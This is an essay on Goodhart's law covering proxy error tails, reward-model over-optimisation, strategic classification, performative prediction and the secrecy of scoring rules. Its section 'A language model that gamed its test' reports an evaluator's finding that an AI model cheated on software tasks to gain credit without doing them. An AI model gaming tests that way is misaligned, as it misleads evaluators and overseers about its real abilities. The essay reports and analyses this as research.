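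To see why the tail matters, suppose that half the employees are good (G = 1) and half are not (G = 0). A good employee with a score of 5 must have an error of 4, and one who isn't good must have an error of 5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an employee with that score is good depends on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. The table gives this chance for four kinds of error. The Laplace distribution in the second row has tails that shrink exponentially, and the errors in the third row are always at least 1.

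| Error | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed, chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | 94% | 84% | 71% | 55% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good employees and 2 for the rest | 67% | 45% | 1.5% | Almost 0% |

With normal errors, an error of 5 is 90 times rarer than an error of 4, so a score of 5 is strong evidence of a good employee. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is nearly as common as one of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence, and a manager would do better to promote people who scored 3 than people who scored 20.

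*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of the first three rows, assuming that the target has an upper limit and the error is independent of the target. Under normal errors, the expected target of the highest-scored cases rises towards its maximum. Under Laplace errors it levels off, and under heavy-tailed errors it returns to the population average.

Earlier papers had reached similar results. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) combined a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error, which is heavy-tailed like the one in the third row. As selection became stricter, the expected target first rose, then fell back to its value without selection. They call this strong Goodhart because the correlation within the selected group turns negative. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions,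 this is weak Goodhart because the target returns to its average, not its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that a heavy-tailed error does little damage when the target has an even heavier tail, because the highest scores then mostly belong to cases with an exceptional target.

Kwa and colleagues study targets with no upper limit. They prove that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected target above the cut-off approaches its ordinary mean as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail is light enough, the expected target grows without bound.

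### When the error depends on the target

All these results except the fourth row of the table assume that the error is independent of the target. In that row every error is normal, but a high score is evidence against the employee. This could happen at a helpline where experienced staff work at a steady pace, while new staff sometimes get stuck for an hour and sometimes give a quick wrong answer. The fastest calls would then come mostly from people who didn't know the product. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and their spread depends on the target, the highest scores come from the cases whose scores vary most. If those cases are worse than average, selecting only the highest scores does worse than picking at random.

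Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of strong Goodhart combines this dependence with a heavy tail. The target is never negative, has a mean of 1 and follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the error exceeds x depends on the target:

P(error > x | G) = exp(−G((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)), for x above η

The smaller G is, the more slowly this chance falls, so the worst cases produce the largest errors. Over the whole population the error follows a power law, and for high cut-offs

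E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1)

which goes to zero, the lowest value the target can take. Moderate selection would still look successful. With η = 1 and b = 3, a calculation from these distributions gives an average target of about 1.8 among the top 13% by proxy, 0.14 among the top 1% and 0.003 among the top 0.25%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that, surprisingly, the formula makes the target collapse faster when the error's tail is lighter (a larger b). This again depends on comparing tails at the same cut-off, m. As m rises, the share of cases above it eventually shrinks at the same rate as the expected target, (η/m)^(b−1), so under extremely strict selection the expected target comes close to the share selected, whatever b is. With b = 3 this is roughly true of the top 0.25% but not of the top 1%, and a lighter tail requires much stricter selection.

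Checking the average size of the errors would not rule out such a failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but a thicker tail where the target is worse. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the expected value of the target falls without limit.

### Does a noisy proxy still help on average?

Many people object to these results on the grounds that the best-scoring case is still the best bet. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* quotes John Maxwell, who argues that if the noise is unrelated to the target and roughly constant in magnitude, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy".

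Under those two conditions he is right. If the error is independent of the target, a case with a higher target value has at least as good a chance of clearing any cut-off as a case with a lower one. So the cases that clear it have an average target value at least as high as the population's. This holds even when the error is heavy-tailed, so selecting on such a proxy may not help, but on average it does no worse than choosing at random.

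Gui and colleagues show that stricter selection always helps, or at least does no harm, if the error is independent and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal, Laplace and uniform errors meet this condition, but heavy-tailed errors do not. If the error is heavy-tailed, a company might do better by promoting its top 10% than its top 1%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, and without it selection can do worse than chance even if no error is large. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a system produces one of three answers.

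| Answer | How often it appears | True acceptability | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

These figures give a correlation of 0.88 between the proxy and acceptability, higher than at the helpline. Suppose a user draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because the user usually gets A instead of B. With more draws, C is more likely to turn up, and the user keeps it whenever it does. By 19 draws, the average acceptability is lower than with one draw.

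*Constructing Goodhart* describes another way for the objection to fail, when people adjust a case instead of choosing among many. Its example is the old story of Soviet nail factories judged on the number of nails they made. A factory that has already made every improvement without a drawback can raise its count only by making the nails smaller or weaker. A comment under the essay gives a geometric version, in which the target is x + y, the proxy is x, and the possible points lie within a circle of radius √2. The best point is x = y = 1, with a total of 2. Raising x from there to its maximum leads to x = √2 and y = 0, where the total is only about 1.41. But if the points were scattered evenly over the circle, choosing those with a high x would raise the average total, because y averages zero whatever x is. The same proxy can therefore be safe for choosing among random candidates and harmful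 for adjusting a good one.

### Reward models

The best measurements of these effects come from language models, because their developers can generate and score thousands of candidate answers. A reward model is trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers use the reward model's score as a proxy for quality when they train a language model or choose among its answers. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change in response to the scores, so best-of-n isolates the effect of selection.

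Most later work builds on a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked the gold score.

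The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d² is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers differ from the language model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at d = α/β, so the peak comes at a quarter of the divergence at which nothing is left. If the gain had all gone by n = 60,000, for example, the best choice would have been about n = 32. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. They also point out that independent normal noise, as in the helpline example, would never make the gold score fall, so something else must have contributed.

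Heavy-tailed error is one possible cause, and it would be especially worrying because developers often penalise KL divergence during training to keep a model close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can earn an enormous average reward from extremely rare outputs while hardly diverging. When they examined two open reward models, the scores for 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they add that the errors are probably not independent of quality, so their reassuring theorems about light-tailed errors, which assume independence, may not apply.

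*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best attainable gain grew very slowly, roughly as √(log N), where N is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In the paper's theoretical model, if every answer is relevant to every question, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain by only about 37%. The data don't firmly settle the exact curve, because log N fits the smallest model almost as well, but both curves flatten quickly.

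The rise and fall also occurs without a trained reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to mark its answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much marked answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger model's marks peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap model's marks climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either marking model could not produce this, because it would shift all of that model's marks equally without changing whether they rose or fell. They accept that the stronger model's marks are not ground truth and that its errors might change as the answers change.

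Gui and colleagues avoided that weakness by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They analysed 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question. Failures among the highest-scored answers were rare, and all were in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy fell detectably for one reward model that saw only the answer, but for none that saw both the question and the answer. With the answer-only model, accuracy peaked at 4 answers per problem instead of 64, and at 256 it was 6 percentage points below the peak.

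Over-optimisation therefore looks uncommon when best-of-n selects from a few dozen or a few hundred answers to checkable questions. The clearest declines in the target come from much heavier selection or long training, and most of the experiments use another model as that target.

### Which kind of tail does a real model have?

The distribution of the scores is the easiest evidence to get. Anyone who can submit enough realistic inputs can plot it, as Kwa and colleagues did. If the highest scores are no more extreme than a normal distribution would predict, the error is unlikely to be heavy-tailed. But the plot can't show whether the error depends on the target, and such dependence can do more harm than a heavy tail.

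To find that out, someone has to measure the target for cases at the very top. Gui and colleagues propose taking the average target among, say, the top 1% of scores and subtracting the average over all cases. A negative result means strict selection does worse than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so an owner can't change the result by rescaling them. Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem at all. In one of their simulations, selection failed even though the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.83. Conversely, in the theoretical model in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a proxy that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly but misgrades all the others still gives nearly the best possible result under moderately strong optimisation.

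A random sample is an inefficient way to get these measurements, since 1,000 cases will include only about ten from the top 1%. Measuring the target for a large share of the top-scored cases and a smaller share of the rest works better. Even then, the check applies only to the levels of selection that the data cover. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores can change the result of choosing the best of 10 by at most about 1% of the target's range on average, but it can ruin a choice among 10,000.

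An investigator can use the scores of known failures to help identify the type of tail. For each score, the investigator plots the logarithm of the share of failures that scored higher. If the errors are independent of the target, a line that falls more and more steeply suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests a plateau, and a line that flattens out suggests a heavy tail.

A model's owner has the scores but often lacks some of the outcomes. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, so it can measure the target for its highest-scored applicants but not for those it rejected. To compare the two groups, it would have to hire some applicants at random. The hospital in the health-cost study could compare patients at every score because it had their later health records. Developers of reward models can check answers in mathematics and code, but for medical advice they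 have to pay for expert judgment or a more expensive model. An outsider with query-only access can collect scores in any of these settings but must measure the target some other way. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the question of how common heavy tails are in real applications to future work.

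## How a score loses meaning once people act on it

The promotions in the last section relied on existing call counts, which nothing the company did afterwards could change. Most scores are easier to change. An owner may try to raise the proxy directly, the people being scored may change the model's inputs, and decisions based on the score may alter the records used to train the next model.

### Raising a proxy that does not cause the target

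At the helpline that assigns calls at random, employees who know the products well answer more calls per hour and also solve more problems. Suppose each extra call per hour is associated with a 5-point increase in problems solved. The manager then buys software that fills in customers' addresses automatically, and everyone answers two more calls an hour. Based on the old relationship, problems solved should rise by 10 points. But the target, problems solved, doesn't change because nobody knows the products any better.

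This is the causal Goodhart effect. In causal notation, the old records give E[Y | X = x], the average target among people who happened to have the proxy value x. The manager needed E[Y | do(X = x)], the average target if someone sets the proxy to x. These averages differ here because product knowledge raises both the proxy and the target, while faster typing raises only the proxy.

The ranking of employees stays the same because everyone gained the same two calls. A manager who checked only the correlation between calls and problems solved would find it unchanged and might think the software had worked. The manager could find out whether it had by giving the software to a random half of the staff and comparing problems solved. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage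 points, an effect that no test of predictive accuracy could have shown.

### Who moves first, and what each side knows

The people being scored can intervene too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this in admissions, some parents would soon buy books just to get their children in and leave them unread, which would make book ownership a worse predictor of how pupils do.

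Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each possible input. Contestant sees the rule and may change the input from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will change the input if doing so secures acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom f's decision on the submitted input matches the true rule's decision on the original input.

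In the full-information version, both players know the costs, the population and the true rule. In the more realistic version, both know the costs, but Jury can only request correctly labelled examples of people who have not yet reacted, and Contestant knows the published rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that work in this field generally assumes people know the rule exactly.

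Because Jury commits first and people then respond, this is a Stackelberg game with Jury as the leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, Jury picks the rule that does best once people have responded to it. In a Nash equilibrium, each side makes the best reply to the other's choice without allowing for its own influence on the other. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) explains that the right equilibrium to use depends on the order in which the players reveal information. A bank that publishes its criteria and sticks to them is a Stackelberg leader, while one that refits its model every year to the applications it received behaves more like a Nash player.

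Suppose that people are qualified if their true value is above 50, and that each extra point costs 0.2. Anyone less than 10 points short of a cut-off will raise their score to reach it, so a published cut-off of 50 admits everyone above 40. Jury can correct this by raising the cut-off to 60, which admits exactly the people above 50. But a qualified person with a true value of 51 must then gain 9 points, at a cost of 1.8, to be admitted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes this objection with a similar example.

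Hardt and colleagues prove that a version of this repair works well whenever costs are "separable", which roughly means that every input has its own price and people pay the difference when they change from one to another. Going from 50 books in a house to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, they show that even closely approximating the best rule is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption in computer science. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it outperformed a standard classifier even when their model of spammers' costs was partly wrong and there was only a little gaming.

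### When some people can game more cheaply than others

Moving the cut-off worked because everybody with the same true value faced the same costs. In reality, one loan applicant has a good accountant and another does not. Suppose a score gives weight w to a feature, and a person can raise the feature by e at a cost of ce²/2. If each point of score is worth 1 to them, their net gain is

we − ce²/2

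which is largest where w − ce = 0, so they raise the feature by e = w/c.

With w = 1, an applicant with an accountant (c = 1) adds 1 to the feature, and an applicant without one (c = 4) adds 0.25. If the second applicant was truly better by 0.5, they end up 0.25 behind. If c were 1 for both, each would add 1 and the second applicant would stay 0.5 ahead. The ranking is wrong here because the applicants' costs differ, and even a lot of gaming would leave it unchanged if everyone did the same amount.

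Halving the weight shrinks the two shifts to 0.5 and 0.125, which puts the better applicant ahead again. The lender then relies less on a feature that was perfectly informative before anyone reacted to it.

### Gaming and real improvement

Jury's payoff in the game above depends on people's original inputs. So if a child reads the new books, becomes a better student and gets in, the admission counts as a mistake by Jury. This convention makes sense for detecting spam or false accounts but is strange for school admissions.

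The worked example can include both responses. Let a person raise the feature by faking, at a cost of gu²/2 for an amount u, or by real improvement, at a cost of rv²/2 for an amount v. They then fake w/g and improve by w/r, and the real share of the total rise is

g/(g + r)

If g = 1 and r = 4, only 20% of the rise is real. The weight w has dropped out, so a lender who lowers it discourages improvement by the same proportion as gaming. Checking claims works better. If spot checks raise the cost of faking from 1 to 16, then at w = 1 faking falls from 1 to 0.0625, improvement stays at 0.25, and the real share goes up to 80%. (This assumes that the two kinds of effort don't compete. Someone with time for only one will choose whichever is cheaper.)

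Raising a feature improves the target only if the feature causes the target. If parents buy books that nobody reads, the score rises and the target does not, even though the parents have not lied. Hardt and colleagues use the word "gaming" only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. A posted score encourages improvement when it rewards something that produces the target and is harder to fake than to do. Marks from a supervised exam come closer to this than a count of books, though pupils can still cram.

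### When the next model learns from the response

Owners usually react to a deteriorating model by retraining it on newer data, but the newer data contain people's responses to the old model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory of this loop. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes or inputs that the model will meet. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and judge the model by its average loss on the data it brings about:

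PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes expected loss on the data that results from its own use. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on that same data, so retraining on the data leaves it unchanged. In strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction, the performatively optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

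Take the lender again. Suppose the target is the applicant's true feature, with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and half the applicants have a cost of 1 and half a cost of 4, whatever their true feature. On data from before anyone reacted, the best weight is 1. When the lender posts that weight, the reported feature becomes a mixture of truth and accountancy, and retraining gives

new weight = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1406w²)

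where w is the old weight and 0.1406 is the variance of 1/c. The weight drops to 0.64. Gaming then becomes less worthwhile, the feature becomes more informative, and the next weight is 0.81. After that come 0.73 and 0.77, and the sequence settles at 0.756, which is the stable point.

| Weight the lender posts | Squared error on the target |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | 0.250 |
| 1, with the old intercept | 0.531 |
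| 1, with the intercept lowered to offset average gaming | 0.141 |
| 0.756, the stable point | 0.061 |
| 0.667, the optimum | 0.056 |

The last two rows also use the best intercept. The model that was perfect on the old data now does worse than no model at all, mostly because its predictions are too high overall, which a lower intercept would fix. Retraining recovers most of the remaining loss, but it doesn't reach the optimum because each new fit treats the current amount of gaming as fixed. A lender who anticipated the response would choose a lower weight to discourage gaming.

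### Predictions that change the outcome

In that example, applicants changed their inputs but not the outcomes being predicted. Predictions can also change the outcomes. If a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. This can happen even when the bank's label is exactly what it cares about, which is a good reason to accept the warning in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the problem is not just Goodhart's law under another name.

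Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which can stand for two groups of borrowers. The bank predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for the risky group and 50% − θ for the safe one. The true rates are 50% ± (μ + εθ), where μ is the real difference in risk and ε is the strength of the bank's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ and ε both at 0.2, a bank that ignores its own influence predicts that 70% of the risky group will default, and 74% do. The stable model correctly predicts 75%, while the optimal model predicts 83% and 77% default. The optimal model's forecasts are further from the true rates, but its squared error on individual borrowers is lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes each person's outcome easier to predict. Hardt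 and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as opposed to learning. A bank that judged its model only on accuracy would have a reason to push more risky borrowers into default.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and otherwise fill it. A forecast of 1 produces an empty road, the next forecast of 0 produces a jam, and the forecasts alternate for ever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

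ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how fast its slope can change. For retraining to settle, people must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. In a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records, borrowers could alter three of the ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

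Even when retraining converges, the model may be wrong about the target. Two districts might have the same number of offences, but by chance the police record 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second. A model trained on these arrests predicts the same split for next year, and the police send 60% of their patrols to the first district. If arrests are proportional to patrols, the records again show 60 and 40. The forecast matches the records, so retraining changes nothing and the model keeps treating two equal districts as unequal. Perdomo and colleagues add that patrols may deter crime. The first district could then become safer than the second and still have more arrests.

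A fall in accuracy can also be a sign of success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict illness partly to prevent it. When they prevent it, the patient they warned stays well, and the records show a false alarm.

### Credit risk and altered accounts

Company accounts are a natural place to look for these effects because lenders have long used them to estimate default risk, and borrowers prepare them. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, model a borrower whose true accounting ratio is x and whose chance of repaying is F(a + bx), where F is a standard curve such as the logistic. The lender sees only the reported ratio. It knows a and b from an earlier group of borrowers who had no reason to manipulate their ratios, and it posts a formula with an intercept and slope of its choice.

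The lender sets an interest rate at which it expects to earn the risk-free rate. If the risk-free rate is zero and the lender recovers half of a defaulted loan, the interest rate for an assessed repayment chance p is 0.5/p − 0.5. A borrower who raises p from 50% to 55% lowers the interest rate by 9.1 percentage points, while one who raises it from 90% to 95% lowers the rate by only 2.9 points. Weak borrowers therefore have the most to gain from inflating their accounts.

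Suppose the lender naively posts the old a and b. When it later refits the model to the reported ratios, the intercept, the slope or both will fall, unless the ratio never predicted repayment (b = 0). But in several of the numerical examples the slope rises, because the weakest borrowers inflate their ratios the most. This bunches the reported ratios together, so each remaining unit of difference predicts a larger difference in repayment.

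Gamba and Hennesy then compare a stable model, which they call a Nash model, with a Stackelberg model that allows for borrowers' reactions. How much the two models differ depends on the cost of manipulation. In one version, the cost rises with the square of the amount of manipulation, as in the worked example above, and the two models are almost identical. The models probably differ more in the worked example because its applicants have unequal costs, while the numerical version of the credit model gives every borrower the same cost.

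In the other version, each borrower decides only whether or not to add a fixed amount δ to the ratio, at a private cost that varies from one borrower to the next. If the true slope b is low, the lender does best to post a lower slope still, so that few people bother. If b is high enough, it does best to post a slope *above* the true one, which tempts the remaining honest borrowers to manipulate as well. Once all of them add δ, the lender can subtract it again by lowering the intercept by bδ:

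F(a − bδ + b(x + δ)) = F(a + bx)

With a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and δ = 0.2, for example, the intercept drops by 0.05 to 0.45. A borrower with a true ratio of 1 reports 1.2 and gets 0.45 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.75, the same credit score as with honest accounts. If manipulation is so easy that everyone does it anyway, the lender doesn't need to make the slope steeper.

This result is fragile because it needs every borrower to inflate by the same known amount, and real accounts can be off by any amount. Gamba and Hennesy describe a related model by Frankel and Kartik, with quadratic costs, in which the best policy is always to make the formula less sensitive. The lender in Gamba and Hennesy's own model cares only about prediction, so the money that borrowers waste on manipulation doesn't count against the exaggerated slope. The stakes may also be small once a lender refits, since in their linear example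 with yes-or-no manipulation, the extra squared error that remains after refitting is below 0.0001.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) studied a case where banks produced the scores used to assess them. German regulators began letting banks use their own models of default risk to determine how much capital they had to hold against a loan. A bank with a lower estimate of risk could hold less capital.

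Banks moved to the new system at different times, so the researchers could compare individual loans made under the old and new rules without relying only on a before-and-after comparison. According to *The limits of model-based regulation*, the estimates that banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. If a bank expected 2% of its loans to fail, an error of one point would mean that 3% failed, or 50% more than expected. Loans made under the new approach also had higher default and loss rates, yet carried significantly lower risk weights, which determine the capital requirement.

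Honest mistakes, such as fitting a model to data from good years, could also produce low estimates. But in a 2021 version of the study, Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at banks that stood to gain more from it, which is hard to explain by honest error. The numbers concern the level of risk, so they don't show whether the estimates also got worse at ranking one loan against another.

American subprime mortgages went wrong in a different way. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) examined loans issued between 1997 and 2006 that lenders had bundled and sold to investors. As this practice spread, lenders began to set interest rates using only the variables they reported to investors, and ignored other relevant information. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives a borrower's job security as an example. Even an accurate credit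 score could come to indicate a higher risk of default, because lenders no longer screened out the borrowers whose problems it missed. This is an example of the Lucas critique, although default models have also failed in periods when private firms securitised hardly any loans.

### A language model that gamed its test

An AI system that developers have optimised to complete tasks may itself game the score by finding ways to get credit without completing them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, so it had to decide how to score the runs in which it detected cheating.

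| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

The same model on the same tasks thus has a horizon of either half a day or well over a week of continuous work, a difference of more than 20 times that comes from the scoring rule alone. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the second row.

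The usual rule seems the most sensible of the three, since a run that cheats gives no evidence that the model can do the task. But the resulting score may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high, if METR missed some cheating and counted those runs as successes. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

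## Whether secrecy protects a score from gaming

Owners' best argument for withholding a model is that applicants can't fake a feature if they don't know it counts. Once the owner publishes the formula, people may change the feature until it no longer separates good cases from bad ones, which hurts honest applicants too. According to NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, governments and companies make this argument about tax audits, counter-terrorism, credit risk and life insurance.

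### When the argument works

A tax office might notice that invented expenses tend to be round numbers, and audit returns that contain many of them. A cheat who learned this could easily write £487 instead of £500. Keeping the rule secret makes sense because few people would guess it, and nobody gains if cheats choose less tidy numbers.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for some features. If a feature is hard to fake, as age is in life insurance, disclosing it changes little. If it is easy to guess, secrecy hides little, since borrowers already know that missed payments count against them. If the owner wants people to improve the feature, disclosure helps, so a life insurer that charges smokers more should want them to know it.

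Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, propose similar tests. They ask how tightly a proxy is tied to the factors that ought to decide the case, how easily people can change it, and whether those changes lead to mistaken decisions. They conclude that blanket claims about disclosure and gaming are overblown, and that lawmakers can often design disclosure rules that benefit society.

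Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, describe gaming as a series of moves and countermoves, in which people adapt to a model and its owner then corrects it. They do not assume that the owner should win. The law sometimes protects people who exploit a proxy and sometimes stops them, and Bambauer and Zarsky complain that legal scholars have little theory of when such exploitation is desirable. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), an earlier draft of Cofone and Strandburg's article, calls their paper one of the few serious attempts to analyse gaming, but says it doesn't go deeply enough into when disclosure causes gaming.

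*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) uses a mathematical model to compare a firm's gains with and without disclosing its algorithm, and finds that the firm does better by disclosing under a broad set of conditions. This could happen if a lender announced that it gives higher scores to applicants who take a bookkeeping course, and those who took it became safer borrowers.

The gaming argument also applies only to a model's inputs and weights, while label bias comes from the choice of label. If the helpline announced that its model predicts calls per hour, applicants would learn little about what to write on the form, but anyone could object that calls per hour is the wrong thing to predict. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, makes a related criticism of proposals to disclose only variables and weights, and wants owners to also provide key information about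 the training data.

### The price of opacity

Secrecy can even make a firm's own predictions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that has toughened its rule to allow for gaming but keeps the rule secret. Applicants see the firm's decisions on some other people and work out an approximate version. If f is the firm's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess, then

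price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the share of people the firm misjudges when they respond to their guess about the rule, and the second is the share it misjudges when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the firm would predict better by publishing the rule.

In the earlier example, people with a true value above 50 are qualified and nobody will raise their score by more than 10 points, so a published cut-off of 60 admits exactly the qualified people. If the firm hides the cut-off and applicants think it is 58, someone at 55 raises their score only to 58, and someone at 59 does nothing because they think they are already safe. The firm rejects both, although both are qualified. The table assumes that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10.

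| Real cut-off | What applicants think it is | Share of people misjudged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 (published) | 0% |
| 60 | 58 | 34% |
| 60 | 62 | 8% |
| 50 | 50 (published) | 34% |
| 50 | 48 | 0% |
| 50 | 52 | 29% |

In the second row, the applicants' guess is wrong only about people who score between 58 and 60, who make up 5% of the population, yet the firm turns away 34% by mistake. People who raise their scores strategically stop exactly where they think the line is, so a small error about the line affects all of them.

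In the last three rows, the firm has made no allowance for gaming. If it publishes its cut-off, unqualified people reach it easily. If it hides the cut-off and they aim too low, it makes no errors. Secrecy can therefore help a firm that has not prepared for gaming and hurt one that has. If half the applicants guess 2 points too low and half guess 2 points too high, the firm misjudges 21% with a hidden cut-off of 60 and 14% with a hidden cut-off of 50. Publishing a cut-off of 60 leads to fewer errors than either, but only because the firm knows what it takes to gain a point and this is the same for everyone.

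Ghalme and colleagues prove a general condition for the price to be positive. Let E be the share of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. All of them would get in under the published rule, and the firm rejects all of them under the hidden one. Rejecting the unqualified ones is a gain, but the published rule misjudges each of these people, so their share is at most err(f, f). This gives

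price of opacity ≥ E − 2 err(f, f)

and the firm loses by secrecy whenever E is more than twice its error under a published rule.

The paper also reports a simulation with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few other cases, and by about 4 points when they could learn from 4,096. With few cases to learn from, about half of the good applicants who would have won approval under a published rule failed to get it. No real borrower changed an application, and the simulation judged applicants by Prosper's own risk rating instead of repayment. The results therefore show that secrecy can greatly increase errors with realistic data, but they don't measure its effect on an actual lender.

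### Some people know more than others

Some people usually learn more about a secret rule than others. Hardt and colleagues warned that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. Ghalme and colleagues mention that campaigners in Germany asked the public to donate data so that they could reconstruct the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA.

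In the example above, an applicant at 51 with a friend at the firm raises their score to 60 and gets in. A better applicant at 57 guesses that 58 is enough and is rejected. Without the secrecy, both would have got in. In the Prosper simulation, borrowers learned from their contacts on the platform. One borrower would have got a loan with her real details, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. She drew the wrong conclusion, altered her application and lost the loan. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) summarises work by Bechavod and colleagues in which groups see only the scores of people like themselves, and this unequal access leads to unfair results.

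The argument that secrecy prevents gaming has a serious problem, because the people most able to find out a secret rule are often those with money, advisers or contacts. They can game a feature while the model's owner still treats it as if nobody were doing so.

### Checking Columbia's figures

American college rankings show both effects of openness. U.S. News & World Report published most of its formula, which gave 35% of the weight to graduation and retention, 10% to spending per student and 8% to class size. Colleges supplied much of the data themselves. The publisher withheld some details, such as how much more a class of under 20 students counted than one of 20 to 29, perhaps to discourage gaming. This can't have helped much, since any college could guess that smaller classes scored better.

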